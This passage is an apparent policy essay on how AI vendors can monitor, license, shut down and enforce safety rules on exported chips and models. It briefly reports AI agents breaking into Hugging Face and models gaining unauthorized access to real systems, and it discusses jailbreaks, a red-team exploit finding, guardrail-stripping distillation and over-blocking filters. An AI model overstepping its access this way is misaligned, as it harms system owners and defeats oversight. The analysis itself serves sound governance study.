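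This is harder near borders. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there would need the chip's answer in less than a millisecond to rule China out, including the time the chip takes to produce its signature. CNAS sees the check's coarseness as an advantage because it can confirm that a chip is outside China without revealing its precise location or anything about its use.

In December 2025, Nvidia presented its fleet software as an optional service to help data centers keep their chips running. TechInformed, citing Reuters, described a location feature that Nvidia had privately shown customers. It would estimate which country a chip was in from telemetry and the time the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. By May 2026, Nvidia had made the software, called Fleet Intelligence, generally available at no charge.

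Nvidia then began requiring some companies to use the service. In early November, Southeast Asian computing providers had to register with it to become official Nvidia cloud partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to AI cloud companies everywhere outside the United States, which must use the software to verify their chips' identity and location. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after shipment.

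Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions of data center chips that Nvidia has sold. The new requirement should raise coverage considerably, although it may not apply to a company that buys chips through a reseller for its own use. No law yet requires the tool, so Nvidia could presumably relax its terms if the political pressure eased.

### Prompts and outputs

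A vendor that hosts the model can see far more of how it is used than one that only monitors chips, because users' prompts and the model's answers are readable on its machines. The vendor can screen both automatically, send suspicious conversations to its staff, and look for patterns in an account over weeks or months. If a user asks the model to sort intercepted military radio messages, the vendor learns a good deal about the purpose of the work, almost none of which it could infer from the user's power consumption.

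Users can still mislead the vendor. Someone who asks a model to find every truck in an aerial photograph could work for a freight company or an army, and may lie if asked which. A careful group can also split a suspicious project into ordinary-looking requests and send them through different accounts. When a developer sells its model through another company's cloud, the cloud company may hold the records, in which case the developer, who knows the model best, doesn't see them.

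The vendor can't see how its system is used when the model runs on the customer's own equipment without a connection. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses twenty methods of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, finds that commercial platforms already offer a broad set of relevant tools, more than people in the policy debate assume. But these tools cover less as models move to local machines and users become less cooperative. This is a problem for a scheme aimed at abusers, because they have the strongest reasons to run models locally.

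### What vendors agree not to see

So far the limits have been technical. Vendors also blind themselves deliberately, because hospitals, banks and governments would otherwise keep their data elsewhere.

Customers can limit what a vendor sees in several ways. A customer can encrypt its files and keep the key, so that the vendor stores data it cannot read. Ordinarily the machine must decrypt the data to work on it, and the operator could read it then. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware. Before releasing the key, the customer requests an attestation from the chip and checks that the protection is switched on. A vendor can use the same technique to check a buyer's machine. Where such protection is missing, contracts often forbid the vendor to inspect customer content, or require it to delete prompts soon after answering them.

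Strong confidential computing could therefore leave the vendor of a vendor-controlled bundle able to count chip-hours and stop service but unable to see what it was serving. Supporters reasonably answer that a customer could prove selected facts about its work, such as that a job stayed below a certain number of operations, without revealing the rest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes using confidential computing for this. *Beyond Training*, however, treats this kind of verification as the main bottleneck and calls for turning it into usable products. Even with such products, proof of a job's size will do little to establish whether its purpose is civilian.

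Someone also has to analyze the data a vendor collects. Most of the current and former officials CSIS interviewed thought that licensing agencies lacked both the staff and the technical skill to analyze data streams from large numbers of exported machines. One asked how "a guy with a gun and a badge" was supposed to interpret them. Both officials and companies preferred to have the manufacturer analyze the data and report anything unusual to the government. Customers would then not have to give all their data to the U.S. government, although CSIS notes that they or their governments might still refuse.

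### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show these limits in practice. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, had been storing recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to the report, the project followed a late 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the system began operating in 2022. By July 2025, Microsoft held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, mostly on servers in the Netherlands. That is equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the recordings had helped it prepare airstrikes. Microsoft said that Nadella had not known what kind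 of data the unit planned to store.

Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products that spring. In May it said it had so far found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged, however, that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the matter further.

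The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the stored files because, as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained on September 25, the company's privacy commitments prevented it from accessing the customer's content. The records contained evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, particularly on the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. It left the ministry's other contracts in place, including those for cybersecurity.

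Supporters of vendor control can fairly point out that Microsoft acted within two months, using records that every cloud company keeps and without reading any of the recordings. Once it had an allegation to test, storage volumes and emails were enough to enforce its terms of service, which prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. But Microsoft had been accumulating these records since 2022 without discovering the project itself. Storage volume doesn't show whether an 11,500-terabyte archive holds phone calls or films. Smith acknowledged that the reporters had sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its promises to customers. The Guardian reported that the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, before Microsoft disabled the services.

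## Can a vendor switch off a system it has exported?

Microsoft could disable the Israeli unit's services because it ran the servers. A vendor that has sold its machines outright has much less power over them. It can withhold updates and spare parts, though this may take years to have much effect, or it can use a remote lock if the chip maker built one in before shipment. Nvidia denies that its chips contain one, so remote disablement is still only a proposal for most of the AI chips that American companies have sold abroad.

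### Four ways to do it

The vendor of a hosted service can close the customer's account. A vendor that has delivered hardware can let a time-limited license expire, send the machine a command to shut down, or withhold updates, parts and support.

| Means | How fast it works | How easily the vendor can reverse it | What the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | Minutes | Easily, if the vendor has kept the customer's data | Trained staff, its own backups, and any model weights it has downloaded |
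| Letting a license expire | Up to the length of the license | Easily, by issuing a new license | Staff, idle hardware, and any weights it can copy to other chips |
| Withholding updates, parts and support | Months or years | Easily at first, less so as faults build up | Staff, weights, and hardware that still works |
| Sending a shutdown command | Seconds if the machine is connected, never if it isn't | Easily if the command only locks the machine, but erased firmware may need a repair visit | Same as for an expired license |

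A vendor that wants to be able to withdraw a model has to keep the weights out of the customer's hands from the start, because weights are easy to copy and use elsewhere. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on a cheap portable drive or in the memory of two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy it in about two minutes. A buyer with access to the weights could therefore lose a whole data center and go on using the model elsewhere on a smaller scale.

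### Closing an account

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner 49.13 percent owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned it on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services within days. *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* (Thyagarajan, 2025) reports that the company lost email and cloud access and complained that it could not reach its own data, despite having paid for its licenses in full. Nayara sued, and the Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft on July 28. The services were back by July 30, and Nayara withdrew its petition, with permission to return to court if it had further trouble.

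Microsoft may have restored Nayara's service for reasons other than the lawsuit. The court had not ruled, and in a statement quoted in Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025), Microsoft mentioned continuing talks with the EU about keeping the service going.

Nayara's refinery cut its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Office software is fairly easy to replace in an emergency, and Nayara found an Indian email provider as a stopgap. A refinery that relied on a hosted AI model to plan maintenance or adjust its processes could have more trouble replacing it, because another model might behave differently and engineers would want to test it first.

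It is less clear who cut off Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). President Trump sanctioned Khan in February 2025, and that May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. According to *Life under sanctions*, Brad Smith denied that Microsoft had cut off the court's services. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account.

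Hugh Milward, a senior Microsoft director, went further on February 10, 2026, when he told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the decision had been the court's and not Microsoft's (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologized to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, but still maintained that it had never suspended services to the court, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

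Both sides could be right, since Khan could have lost one account while the rest of the court kept working. That is somewhat encouraging for supporters of vendor control, because an account-based service lets a vendor remove one named person from a large organization. Anthropic could not be nearly that selective in June 2026, when it had to disable its models for everyone. But where the vendor and the customer both hold administrator rights, outsiders may be unable to tell which of them acted, or under what pressure. The court plans to replace Microsoft's workplace software with openDesk, a German alternative, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*.

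### Withholding updates, parts and support

Nayara also lost support from SAP, the German company whose software handles its accounts, supplies, maintenance and payroll. SAP stopped providing expert help, closed its download portal to Nayara, and withheld the developer keys needed to modify the software. The list of withdrawn services does not include the software already installed at Nayara, so this case is a good test of what happens when a vendor leaves a system running but stops supporting it.

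Nayara called SAP's software its "central nervous system" in its petition to the Delhi High Court, described in Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*. The software had been fitted to Nayara's operations over 18 years, and Nayara said it could not switch to another product. It expected more software failures and inconsistent data without patches and bug fixes.

The trouble became acute when India changed its goods and services tax in September 2025. Jha reports in *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP* that, according to Nayara's lawyers, the company could no longer issue invoices because it could not download the module for the new rules. SAP replied that it hadn't released a patch for those rules to any company. The judge refused urgent relief, and Nayara waited about a year for an order in its favor.

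Nayara kept refining oil in the meantime. Withholding support hurts most when circumstances outside the system change, such as when a tax law changes or someone discovers a security flaw. An AI data center would have similar problems, since new models often need new supporting software. But a buyer content with the models it already has could keep running them for a long time.

Chips also break, though slowly. In 2024, Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, during which faulty chips or chip memory caused 220 unexpected interruptions. Even if every one of those interruptions had meant a dead chip, the losses would come to about 9 percent a year:

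220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09

At that rate, a buyer with 1,000 chips and no replacements would still have about 750 after three years. The real figure would probably be higher, because engineers can fix some faults by restarting the machine. Power supplies and cooling equipment fail too, but the buyer can often get those from other companies.

The F-35 fighter depends much more heavily on its supplier. In early 2025, after European commentators speculated that Washington could disable allied jets remotely, the Pentagon's F-35 office said that the aircraft has no kill switch. This did not entirely reassure buyers, because Washington hardly needs a kill switch when the jet relies on American software, regularly updated data files that help it recognize threats, and a pool of spare parts shared among the countries that fly it. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that, even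 with the full support of the US government, only about 55 percent of American F-35s were fit for missions that March, partly because of slow repairs and missing parts. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists control through embedded software, rising costs and a desire for strategic autonomy among the reasons why Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the plane.

Withholding parts would probably give a vendor less leverage over an AI cluster than over an F-35, at least until the buyer wants the next generation of chips. A jet that lacks one vital part can't fly, but if one chip in a thousand fails, a cluster's operators can route work around it. Buyers can also look for replacements in the large resale market for AI chips, both legal and illegal.

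### Licenses that expire

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes putting a dedicated security module on every high-performance data center chip to enforce expiring licenses, like those in Petrie's design. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licenses.

In a simple version, each chip has its own identity and a copy of the issuer's public key. The issuer signs a license that names the chip and sets a limit on its use. The module checks the signature and lets the chip run until it reaches the limit. The license is a small file that a technician can bring in on a memory stick, so the method works even in a data center with no outside connection. The module needs a clock that the owner can't set back. It could instead count the hours the chip has run, but a buyer could then save up licensed hours by leaving chips idle.

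The license period limits how much a buyer can compute after the vendor decides to cut it off. If each chip gets a new license only when the old one runs out, a buyer with 30-day licenses could keep running for up to 30 more days, and for 15 on average. In 30 days, the customer with 1,000 H100s from the earlier example could perform up to about 10²⁴ more operations. With one-day licenses, it could perform at most a thirtieth of that, about 3.4 × 10²².

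The shorter license makes every honest customer depend on the renewal service every day. If chips come up for renewal evenly around the clock, a six-hour fault in the service stops a quarter of those on one-day licenses, and a full-day fault stops all of them. If every license expires at midnight, a fault at midnight stops them all at once. With 30-day licenses spread evenly over the month, the six-hour fault would stop fewer than 1 percent. A milder failure of this kind occurred in May 2019, when Mozilla let a security certificate expire and its Firefox browser disabled nearly all of its users' add-ons.

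Chips can collect their licenses early to reduce this risk. If a license lasts *L* days and the chip collects a new one every *r* days, it always has at least *L* − *r* days left:

outage that every chip can survive = *L* − *r*

time left to a cut-off buyer = between *L* − *r* and *L*

A seven-day license renewed daily would keep chips running through a six-day outage of the renewal service, but it would also let a buyer keep using them for six or seven days after the vendor cut it off. The vendor can't give honest customers a longer grace period without also giving it to the buyer it wants to stop, because in both cases the chip stops receiving new licenses.

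The right license period depends on what the vendor is trying to prevent. For smuggling, 30 days seems short enough, as it is only about 2 percent of a system's four-year working life. For a training run that takes months, a week might be short enough. Even a one-day license is too long to stop someone who is using a model to break into a power company's network, so the vendor needs to be able to close the account immediately.

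None of this works if the buyer can break the module. CNAS acknowledges that commercial security features are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate protection. Before then, they could make chips "tamper-evident", so an inspector could at least see that someone had interfered with them.

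rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would allow easier exports of chips with such features, including offline licensing, but only to allied or neutral countries. It considers the risk of circumvention too high in China and Russia. That is sensible for direct sales, though smuggling can bring the same chip to China anyway, where a skilled laboratory can work on it for months. The proposal partly allows for this by asking for security that costs time or money to defeat on each chip, so that breaking one does not free thousands.

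### Sending a shutdown command

With a shutdown command, the machine runs normally until it receives a signed order to stop, so the command works only if the machine is connected and listening for the order.

In the best-known example, Russian troops took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, in spring 2022. CNN reported that some of it traveled more than 1,100 kilometers to Chechnya, where the thieves found they could not start the combine harvesters because they had been locked remotely. The dealership could also track the machines by GPS. CNN's source said the thieves were looking for help bypassing the locks, and could still make some money by selling the machines for parts.

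This was a very favorable case for remote disablement. The machines were stolen, their rightful owner wanted them stopped, and the thieves apparently did not expect a lock. The vendor of an exported AI system may instead be acting against a customer that paid for the hardware and denies wrongdoing. A professional chip smuggler would also know about the lock and keep the machines off any network that could deliver the command. An expiring license would still stop those machines eventually, which is its main advantage over a remote command. Disabling an AI server may also achieve less than disabling a harvester, because someone with the server may be able to copy the model from its disks and run it elsewhere.

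### The off switch as a target

Any switch that can stop thousands of machines will attract people who want to use it for their own reasons. Nvidia made this argument in August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned it about supposed back doors in its chips. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Security engineers try to layer defenses so that no single failure can bring down a system, and Reber objects that a hardwired switch makes such a failure possible. Nvidia's processors are also used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar, where a malicious shutdown could endanger lives.

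Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government hold keys to decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government's access undermined users' confidence in it. CSIS adds that European and Asian firms sold alternatives by promoting their privacy, and that American companies lost business.

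Reber also rejects the comparison with the remote find and wipe features on a phone, because the phone's owner controls them. He likens a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

CNAS had answered some of this a year and a half earlier, arguing that on-chip licensing does not require secret monitoring or insecure back doors and that companies already use similar mechanisms. Apple's chips, for example, stop unauthorized applications from being installed on iPhones, and Google remotely checks whether the chips in its data centers have been compromised. CNAS would use the licensing mechanism mainly on specialized data center chips, so it would not affect most scanners and radar sets. It also wants public prizes for outsiders who attack the designs and find flaws before anyone relies on them.

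Licensing is also safer than a shutdown command if the signing key is stolen, which I think supporters could make more of. A thief with the key that signs shutdown commands can stop every connected machine within seconds, while one with the key that signs licenses can only keep machines running, which is bad for export control but harmless to a hospital that uses them. To stop the machines, an attacker would have to disable the renewal service and keep it down until the licenses ran out. If each machine collected a new 30-day license every day, the issuer would have 29 days to restore the service.

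The CNAS design still has a weakness because its module would also block chips with outdated firmware, so customers would have to install updates. An attacker with the firmware-signing key could send out a destructive update, and a careless engineer could do so by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and some hospitals had to postpone operations. Any software that updates itself remotely carries this risk, but compulsory updates also prevent customers from waiting to see whether an update causes problems for others.

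A well-designed license would answer much of Nvidia's security objection, especially with a long renewal period. It would not answer the complaint about the parking brake, because the buyer would know about the lock but someone else would still control it. Nvidia has a commercial interest in making this complaint, since customers might prefer a competitor's chip without a lock, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

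### Who may order a shutdown, and what protects a hospital?

A vendor may suspend a customer on its own initiative if their contract allows it. The vendor's home government can also use export controls or sanctions to order it to stop serving the customer. The customer's government may then forbid the vendor to cut off service, as happened with SAP.

SAP told the Delhi High Court that its officials could be jailed in Germany if it restored Nayara's services in breach of EU sanctions. On September 21, 2026, the court nevertheless ordered SAP India to resume them. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reports that the court cited the contract, which gave Indian law priority over conflicting foreign rules, and distinguished SAP's Indian subsidiary from its German parent. The court also considered that Nayara meets about 8 percent of India's energy needs and that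 war with Iran had disrupted oil supplies. The order is interim, so the court has yet to decide the whole case.

Such an order may be difficult to obey. SAP had said that it did not provide the support purely from India, and a chip license would likewise depend on staff abroad if only people in California could sign one. A Malaysian judge could order the vendor's local subsidiary to renew a license, but the subsidiary might be unable to do so. Giving it a signing key would solve this problem but would also let a Malaysian court overrule a shutdown that Washington had ordered.

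US officials have legal ways to soften a cut-off. When they add someone to a sanctions list, they can issue a general license permitting specified dealings that the sanctions would otherwise forbid. They issued a new one in August 2026 when they sanctioned the ICC's president and a senior trial lawyer, according to Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026). An export authority could similarly let a sanctioned cloud company keep serving hospitals while its other customers lost access. The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act would, according to CSIS, have prohibited features that disable functionality without due process, but that process would have to be fast to help an intensive care unit.

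How a vendor cuts off a suspected abuser also matters to other customers in the same data center, such as a hospital. An operator can close the abuser's account and leave the hospital's open. But the same chip may analyze the hospital's scans in the morning and run another customer's work at night, so an expired chip-level license would stop both.

Regulators could instead slow the chips down. The rebuilding.tech proposal includes limiting how fast chips exchange data, which would badly hamper large training runs spread over many chips. A hospital or a criminal running a modest model on one or two chips might hardly notice, so this method suits a vendor worried about large-scale training better than one worried about everyday misuse.

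A hospital could also hold an emergency license, perhaps valid for 90 days, that it could use without asking the vendor. That would give it time to move to another supplier or get a court hearing, though Nayara's dispute with SAP took much longer than 90 days to produce an order. Vendors would have to limit these licenses to a few chips per hospital, or smugglers would buy through hospitals.

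## Can vendor control make foreign users keep to safety rules?

A vendor can enforce safety rules fairly well while it hosts the model, but hardly at all once users have the weights. Safety compliance means routinely blocking dangerous uses, patching models, reporting incidents and withdrawing unsafe versions, which should make a shutdown unnecessary. A vendor that hosts the model can do all of this remotely, whichever country the users are in. But its filters miss some dangerous uses, some users hide who they are, and the vendor has its own reasons to be lenient.

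### How a host enforces its rules

The rules begin with a usage policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, bars even approved security professionals from using the company's models for extortion or election interference.

To enforce the policy, the vendor trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters. The most important filters are classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls its "safety margin". A user who finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, will then often reach only the harmless material in the margin. The margin also means that honest programmers get refused more often.

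Even a good filter needs someone watching it. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of attempts at some dangerous task, and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A host can notice an attacker's repeated failed attempts to get past the filter and close the account long before the hundredth. If the attacker runs the same model and filter on their own computer, no one is monitoring the attempts, so the attacker can keep trying.

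Hosting helps most with patching. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to exploit one. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Users got it when service resumed on July 1, without having to install it or being able to decline it. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that blocked requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also interrupts routine coding work more often, and users can't opt out of this.

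A host can report an incident only after noticing it, and some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* therefore requires the company to keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default. Withdrawing an unsafe version is simpler because the host can stop running it. Every customer then loses that version at once, including any that spent months testing their own software with it.

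### One model under two sets of rules

A host can also set different rules for different customers using the same model. Anthropic did this on November 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are one underlying model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

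The safeguards seem to hinder most users only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent on a test of scientific work by AI agents. The company attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards.

Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
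|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

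Applicants prove their identity, and organizations also supply a business registration number. For the two higher tiers, an organization must attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. If it exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

This would suit an exported bundle well, because a vendor could serve a bank and a school from the same data center in Malaysia and give only the bank's security team the more permissive rules. It could also tighten those rules later without changing the hardware. Anthropic already applies its policies for these models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a vendor can enforce its rules on machines it doesn't own.

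The tiers also show how much control a foreign buyer would give up. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. An Indonesian grid operator that wanted to test its own control systems by attacking them with the model would therefore need the cooperation of both. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

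### Why downloaded weights are different

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without the vendor's filters and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The vendor may publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. If the license forbids misuse, the vendor would have to find out about the misuse and then sue to enforce it.

A sealed appliance gives the vendor an intermediate level of control. The weights stay locked inside and the filters can run there, so the vendor can still block dangerous requests. But without a connection, the vendor can't install a patch or see signs of misuse in the logs until a technician visits. If Anthropic had sold Fable 5 in sealed appliances serviced once a month, some would still have been running the old classifier in late July.

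Downloadable models also limit what a host can achieve by policing its own models. When Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report, it found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has released Kimi models for anyone to download. For that task, cutting off Fable 5 worldwide gave very little protection. Safeguards on a hosted model do much more good when the model can do something dangerous that downloadable ones can't. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 such a model, because it finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other. But the benefit lasts only until somebody releases a comparable model for download.

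### What hosts have caught and missed

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russians ran a fake research center in Latin America, largely to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the center's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranians placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines.

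NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians running one campaign used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. A propaganda filter would probably have missed these reports. Because OpenAI hosts the model, its investigators could read the reports, which described the whole operation. The case strongly supports hosting as a way to monitor end use.

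The ban came late, though. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators described using a fake email address in May, about five months before the announcement. They had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's block on Russia. Users in another pro-Russian campaign, which OpenAI shut out in August, had done the same, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026).

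Losing access to ChatGPT might not stop such a campaign either. Human researchers seem to have written much of what the fake center published, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) had warned in February that such groups may use several AI models. The vendor of an exported bundle could face a harder decision than OpenAI did, because the propagandists might work for the government that bought the system. They would then have a legitimate account and would not need a VPN.

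#### Copying the model through its answers

A user can also copy a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reports that the agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' AI development.

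This is cheap. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a billion tokens of answers would cost $40,000, plus a smaller charge for the questions.

A developer who distills a model decides which safeguards the copy has. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April that distillation can strip out guardrails (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). If the developer then publishes the copy's weights, nobody can recall them.

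OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese firms of distillation months before the advisory, so they were detecting at least some of it. They also had a strong commercial reason to stop it, since the copies compete with their own products. Their failure to do so is discouraging for plans that rely on vendors to police customers they want to keep. The US government's promise to help may not change much. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's plan will frighten China's AI labs.

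An exported bundle could make distillation easier or harder. Each new data center abroad adds customers who might relay questions for a Chinese developer. But a vendor with thirty large, verified customers in one country can set a limit for each and ask about a sudden jump in use, which is much harder with millions of anonymous accounts. The vendor would still have trouble telling distillation from a legitimate bulk job, such as summarizing an archive.

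#### Access that someone has resold

The Chinese companies got some of their access through a gray market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that let them get around geographic restrictions, according to a thenote.app summary of the advisory. The vendor may know only the intermediary, as with brokers who rent out chips.

Criminals could also buy access through a reseller, for instance after a vendor had banned them. If the vendor then closed the reseller's account, the criminals could move to another reseller or download an open model.

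Checking the customer at the start is not enough for a bundle, because access can be resold. Anthropic's cyber program has further controls that a vendor could use. Participants must replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen or resold key soon stops working. From December 15, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Participants also need separate approval to serve their own customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let those customers prompt the model directly. This blocks an obvious way to resell access, but it would also prevent a local company from using the special access to build an ordinary chatbot. Few customers would buy a national bundle if the vendor applied the same rule to all of it.

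### Is the vendor a sound enforcer?

The vendor that enforces the safety rules also writes them, earns money from the customers it polices, and sometimes causes the harm itself.

The money matters most with large customers. Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that AI companies' efforts against misuse have had "mixed success" and that the companies must balance prevention against easy access to their products. Business customers objected to the 30-day storage rule, for example, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic announced a replacement on September 1.

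Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which the company designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of serious misuse over time and send any warning directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review it. This is sensible for a bank whose main worry is a stolen password or a rogue employee. But if the customer is a security ministry that is itself misusing the model, the warning goes to that ministry. The vendor's real-time filters would still apply, but they are weakest against misuse spread over many innocent-looking requests, which was the reason for storing the data.

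Anthropic also changes its filters when it sees fit. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent because they were stopping too much legitimate work, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It kept its blocks on virology and toxicology. That may well have been the right decision, since a filter that keeps interrupting honest biologists drives them to other models, but a government that had bought the system for its hospitals would have had no say in it.

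In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A buyer that gives administrator rights over a national data center to a vendor should want to know how well that vendor controls its own agents.

Vendors sometimes put safety ahead of sales. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards and accepted that the filters would annoy paying users. A vendor also has a reputation to protect, and a government can take its best product off the market overnight. These pressures are strongest for misuse that would embarrass the vendor at home. They are probably weaker for misuse such as a friendly government's surveillance of its own citizens, which might never become public.

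### Who could check the vendor?

Independent auditors could test the safeguards and publish what they find. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export program, so a foreign buyer might want a second opinion. After Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, it planned an independent review with the evaluation group METR. Such a review can go deeper than a certificate like the one Anthropic holds under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how a company manages AI, because a company with good procedures can still have a model that is easy to jailbreak.

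Buyers could do some of the testing themselves. IFP proposes that export packages include a "sovereign evaluations toolkit", with software for standard tests and hardware to run the model. Buyers could test how easily users can jailbreak the model, whether it helps with chemical or biological weapons, and whether it complies with local law. Confidential computing would let them run these tests on their own premises without seeing the weights. IFP wants CAISI to lead the design, and presents the toolkit mainly as a way to win trust in American models.

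The toolkit would be more valuable if buyers could use it continually. A vendor can change a hosted model or its filters at any time, so a test from March is weak evidence about the system running in June. The buyer would need to repeat its tests after each update and get attestation that the tested version is the one in service. These tests would still cover only the model and its filters. To find out whether the vendor's staff act on warnings, the buyer could open test accounts, break the rules in harmless ways, and see how long the accounts stay open.

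The last remedy is reporting to a regulator, and the choice of regulator matters. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, but it has made no such promise to Malaysia or Brazil. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to EU authorities. Smaller countries could ask for the same in the contract for a bundle.

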